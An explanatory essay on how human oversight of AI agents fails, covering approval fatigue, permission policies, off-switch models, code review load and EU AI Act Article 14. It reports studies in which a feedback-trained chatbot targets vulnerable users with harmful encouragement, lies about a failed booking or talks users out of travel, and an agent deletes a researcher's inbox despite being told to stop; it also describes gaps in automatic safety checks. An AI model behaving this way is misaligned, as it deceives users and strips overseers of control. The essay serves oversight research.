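A chatbot usually knows little about paid raters, but it can learn a good deal about a user from their conversation before the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot model on this kind of feedback, using other language models to simulate the users.

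In one setting, users sought encouragement for something harmful, such as returning to drug use. Before training, the chatbot almost always responded properly. When all users rewarded encouragement, it learned to encourage them. The researchers then made only 2% of users vulnerable in this way and gave those users a background suggesting they were easily led. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else sound advice.

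A calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose users click thumbs up 90% of the time when pleased and 10% when displeased. Suppose also that 2% of users are vulnerable and are pleased by harmful encouragement but not by sound advice, while the reverse is true of everyone else. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets approval in 88.4% of conversations. One that gives the vulnerable users harmful encouragement and everyone else sound advice gets 90%. The gain is only 1.6 percentage points, but nothing in the reward offsets it.

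Selective behaviour is also hard to detect. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety training data, even when it made up three quarters of the total, improved the scores on those tests but reduced the harm very little.

Williams and colleagues also used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings. In another, users asked the chatbot to book a trip and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded when it was trained without the filter. Adding the filter stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead. The harm is harder for a filter to detect when the chatbot changes what users want than when it gives them a false belief.

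No real users took part, and the simulated ones were deliberately easy to exploit. The experiment therefore shows that training can find a vulnerable minority if one exists and rewards the wrong thing. Chandna and colleagues, despite their criticism of Wen's study, accept that training on user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in commercial systems. (Carroll worked on both papers.)

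### Approval by habit

Coding agents commonly ask for approval before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of poor review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests if one in 200 were dangerous. A better measure comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after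 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check. The testers had no files of their own at risk, and people guarding their own work might do better. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start.

Many users turn off permission requests altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had let actions through automatically in 80 reports, and in 31 the request gave the user too little information, typically by showing a command without its effect on the files.

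Fatigue is only part of the explanation, because people also approve unwanted actions in short sessions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action individually, a second decided only on those a model referred to them, and a third wrote standing rules in advance.

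| Arrangement | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model chooses what to ask | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the least. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they had decided very little in advance. When the requests came, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Some of those approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. But 17 of the 23 people asked also let it read private messages. All three groups felt about equally in control, so an overseer's sense of control is a poor guide to how much control they have. Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rules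 group, which makes the comparison weaker than a fully randomised one.

Programmers who review finished code face a related problem of volume. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which large changes and time pressure made reviewers miss more defects. AI increases both. Most reviewers surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) had more proposed changes to review because of AI, and developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) felt pressure to work faster. Those developers also described colleagues who submitted AI-written code they couldn't explain, leaving reviewers to work out its purpose alone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that changes with an AI co-author got fewer recorded reviews and were merged into the main program sooner than changes written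 only by humans.

### When the reviewer can't act, or the AI doesn't ask

A stop button gives an overseer power only if the overseer can use it. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), this requires, among other things, authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation, and the intervention must be affordable and arrive in time. Yan describes a case in which the intervention came too late. A safety researcher had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the agent to interpret, and nothing outside the agent enforced it.

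*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) presents a simple model in which an AI can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to allow or forbid the action. If the AI is unsure what the person wants and the person knows, waiting is best, because the person will block only the harmful actions. This supports the idea that an AI with the right goals would always ask, but only under the model's assumptions.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the AI knows. The person and the AI still want the same thing, and the person still reasons perfectly. In one example, an AI has a script for deleting a user's unwanted files. The computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the script is type A or type B, with every combination equally likely. Only the AI sees the type. Both get the points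 below if the script runs and 0 if it doesn't.

| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the user can see only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. If the AI always asks, the user refuses on version 1, where the script would lose 0.75 points on average, and agrees on version 2. Now suppose the user can see the full number. The next table compares the average points when the AI always asks and when it runs type A immediately and asks only about type B.

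| What the user sees | AI always asks | AI runs type A without asking |
|---|---|---|
| First digit only | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Full version number | 1.17 | 1.33 |

The best AI asks a poorly informed user every time, but stops asking about type A when the user is better informed. If the AI always asked, a user on version 1.0 would have to refuse both types to avoid the loss of 5, and would give up the 1 point from type A. If the AI asks only about type B, a user on version 1.0 can refuse, avoid that loss, and still get the 1 point. The same result holds for a user who never considers what a question implies about the script.

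If the AI could tell the user the script's type, it could go back to asking every time. The user would then refuse only the two harmful combinations, and the average would rise to 1.67. But Garber and colleagues prove that a channel that can't carry everything the AI knows can also make the best AI ask less often. Adding information or messages never lowers the best achievable score, but designers can't assume that it will make an AI ask more often.

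An AI that skips a question is therefore not necessarily hostile, but an overseer who notices the missing question can't tell whether the AI shares the user's goals. The model also assumes that questions place no burden on people and that people answer them rationally. Fatigue undermines both assumptions, giving a helpful AI more reason not to ask and making the answers it does get less useful.

### Protecting the reviewer's judgement

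There is much better evidence that reviewers need help than that any particular remedy works.

Reviewers can look for evidence that doesn't pass through the agent, most simply by running its code themselves. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers, who ranked running the code about one place higher among eight activities when an AI had written it. The ranking shows what reviewers consider worth their time but doesn't measure how many faults they catch. The students in Wen's study also ran the programs, but the trained model's wrong programs still passed the three to five tests the students wrote. Their test results didn't depend on the model's explanations, but training had rewarded the model for passing simple tests. Reviewers also need unusual tests, which take longer to write.

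When an agent asks for permission to run a command, software outside the agent could work out what the command would change and show this to the reviewer. Even an accurate description may not be enough, because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself, for example in the steps that came before (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026).

A second reviewer helps if the two miss different things. None of these studies tested a second human, but Anthropic's experiment lets us compare its human testers with its automatic check. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 (5%) of the 116 it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943. The testers' overall refusal rate was much higher, at 13.6%, which suggests that they and the check tended to overlook the same commands. The testers were also answering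 all the routine requests, and might have done better if they had seen only a few.

The automatic check also has weaknesses. It missed 12% of Apollo Research's synthetic attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In Yan's experiment, a model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but people approved 46% of them. The model had found the right actions to refer, but this helped only when people then rejected them.

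Overseers can measure vigilance by planting errors, as Anthropic did. The burden is modest if the planted errors can't do harm. Planting one in every hundred requests adds 1% to the workload. But a reviewer who answers 100 requests a day would then see only about 20 planted errors in a month, and an estimate of the share of errors the reviewer catches could easily be off by 15 percentage points. Anthropic's experiment shows that the method reveals a problem, but doesn't show that it makes reviewers more alert. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Wen and colleagues found such a gap in automated detection. In earlier work, a probe of a model's internal states detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly, but a similar probe did no better than chance on the errors that RLHF had made more convincing.

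Asking fewer questions saves time. Anthropic says that letting its agent work freely inside a sealed-off area cut requests by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The protection then depends on whether someone set the boundary correctly. Yan's results show that a shorter list doesn't guarantee better answers. Similarly, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found in a simulation with assumed levels of fatigue that fewer requests helped only if the remaining ones mattered.

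Asking reviewers better-chosen questions looks more promising. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous, but they evidently read it. The agent may still not follow a plan they approve.

A delay before irreversible steps would have given the researcher with the disappearing messages a chance to intervene. Nuclear inspectors impose a similar pause by requiring matching records before an operator welds a canister shut. None of these studies measured how much a delay helps with AI agents, and every delay holds up legitimate work. A delay also doesn't help if nobody looks at the evidence in the meantime, since someone who approves by habit can do so an hour later. Salerno and colleagues recommend making clear which actions a user can reverse, which would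 let designers limit delays to the irreversible ones.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Most coding assistants fall outside this category. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. In the threat model's terms, these duties protect epistemic access and causal power.

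The article also requires a design that enables overseers to remain aware that they may trust the output automatically or too much, a tendency known as *automation bias*. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Whether the duty already binds a particular system therefore depends on the outcome of that proposal.

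Article 14 sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors, and it doesn't mention fatigue or workload. A provider could warn overseers about automation bias and install a working stop button, and the system could still send them more requests than anyone could read carefully.
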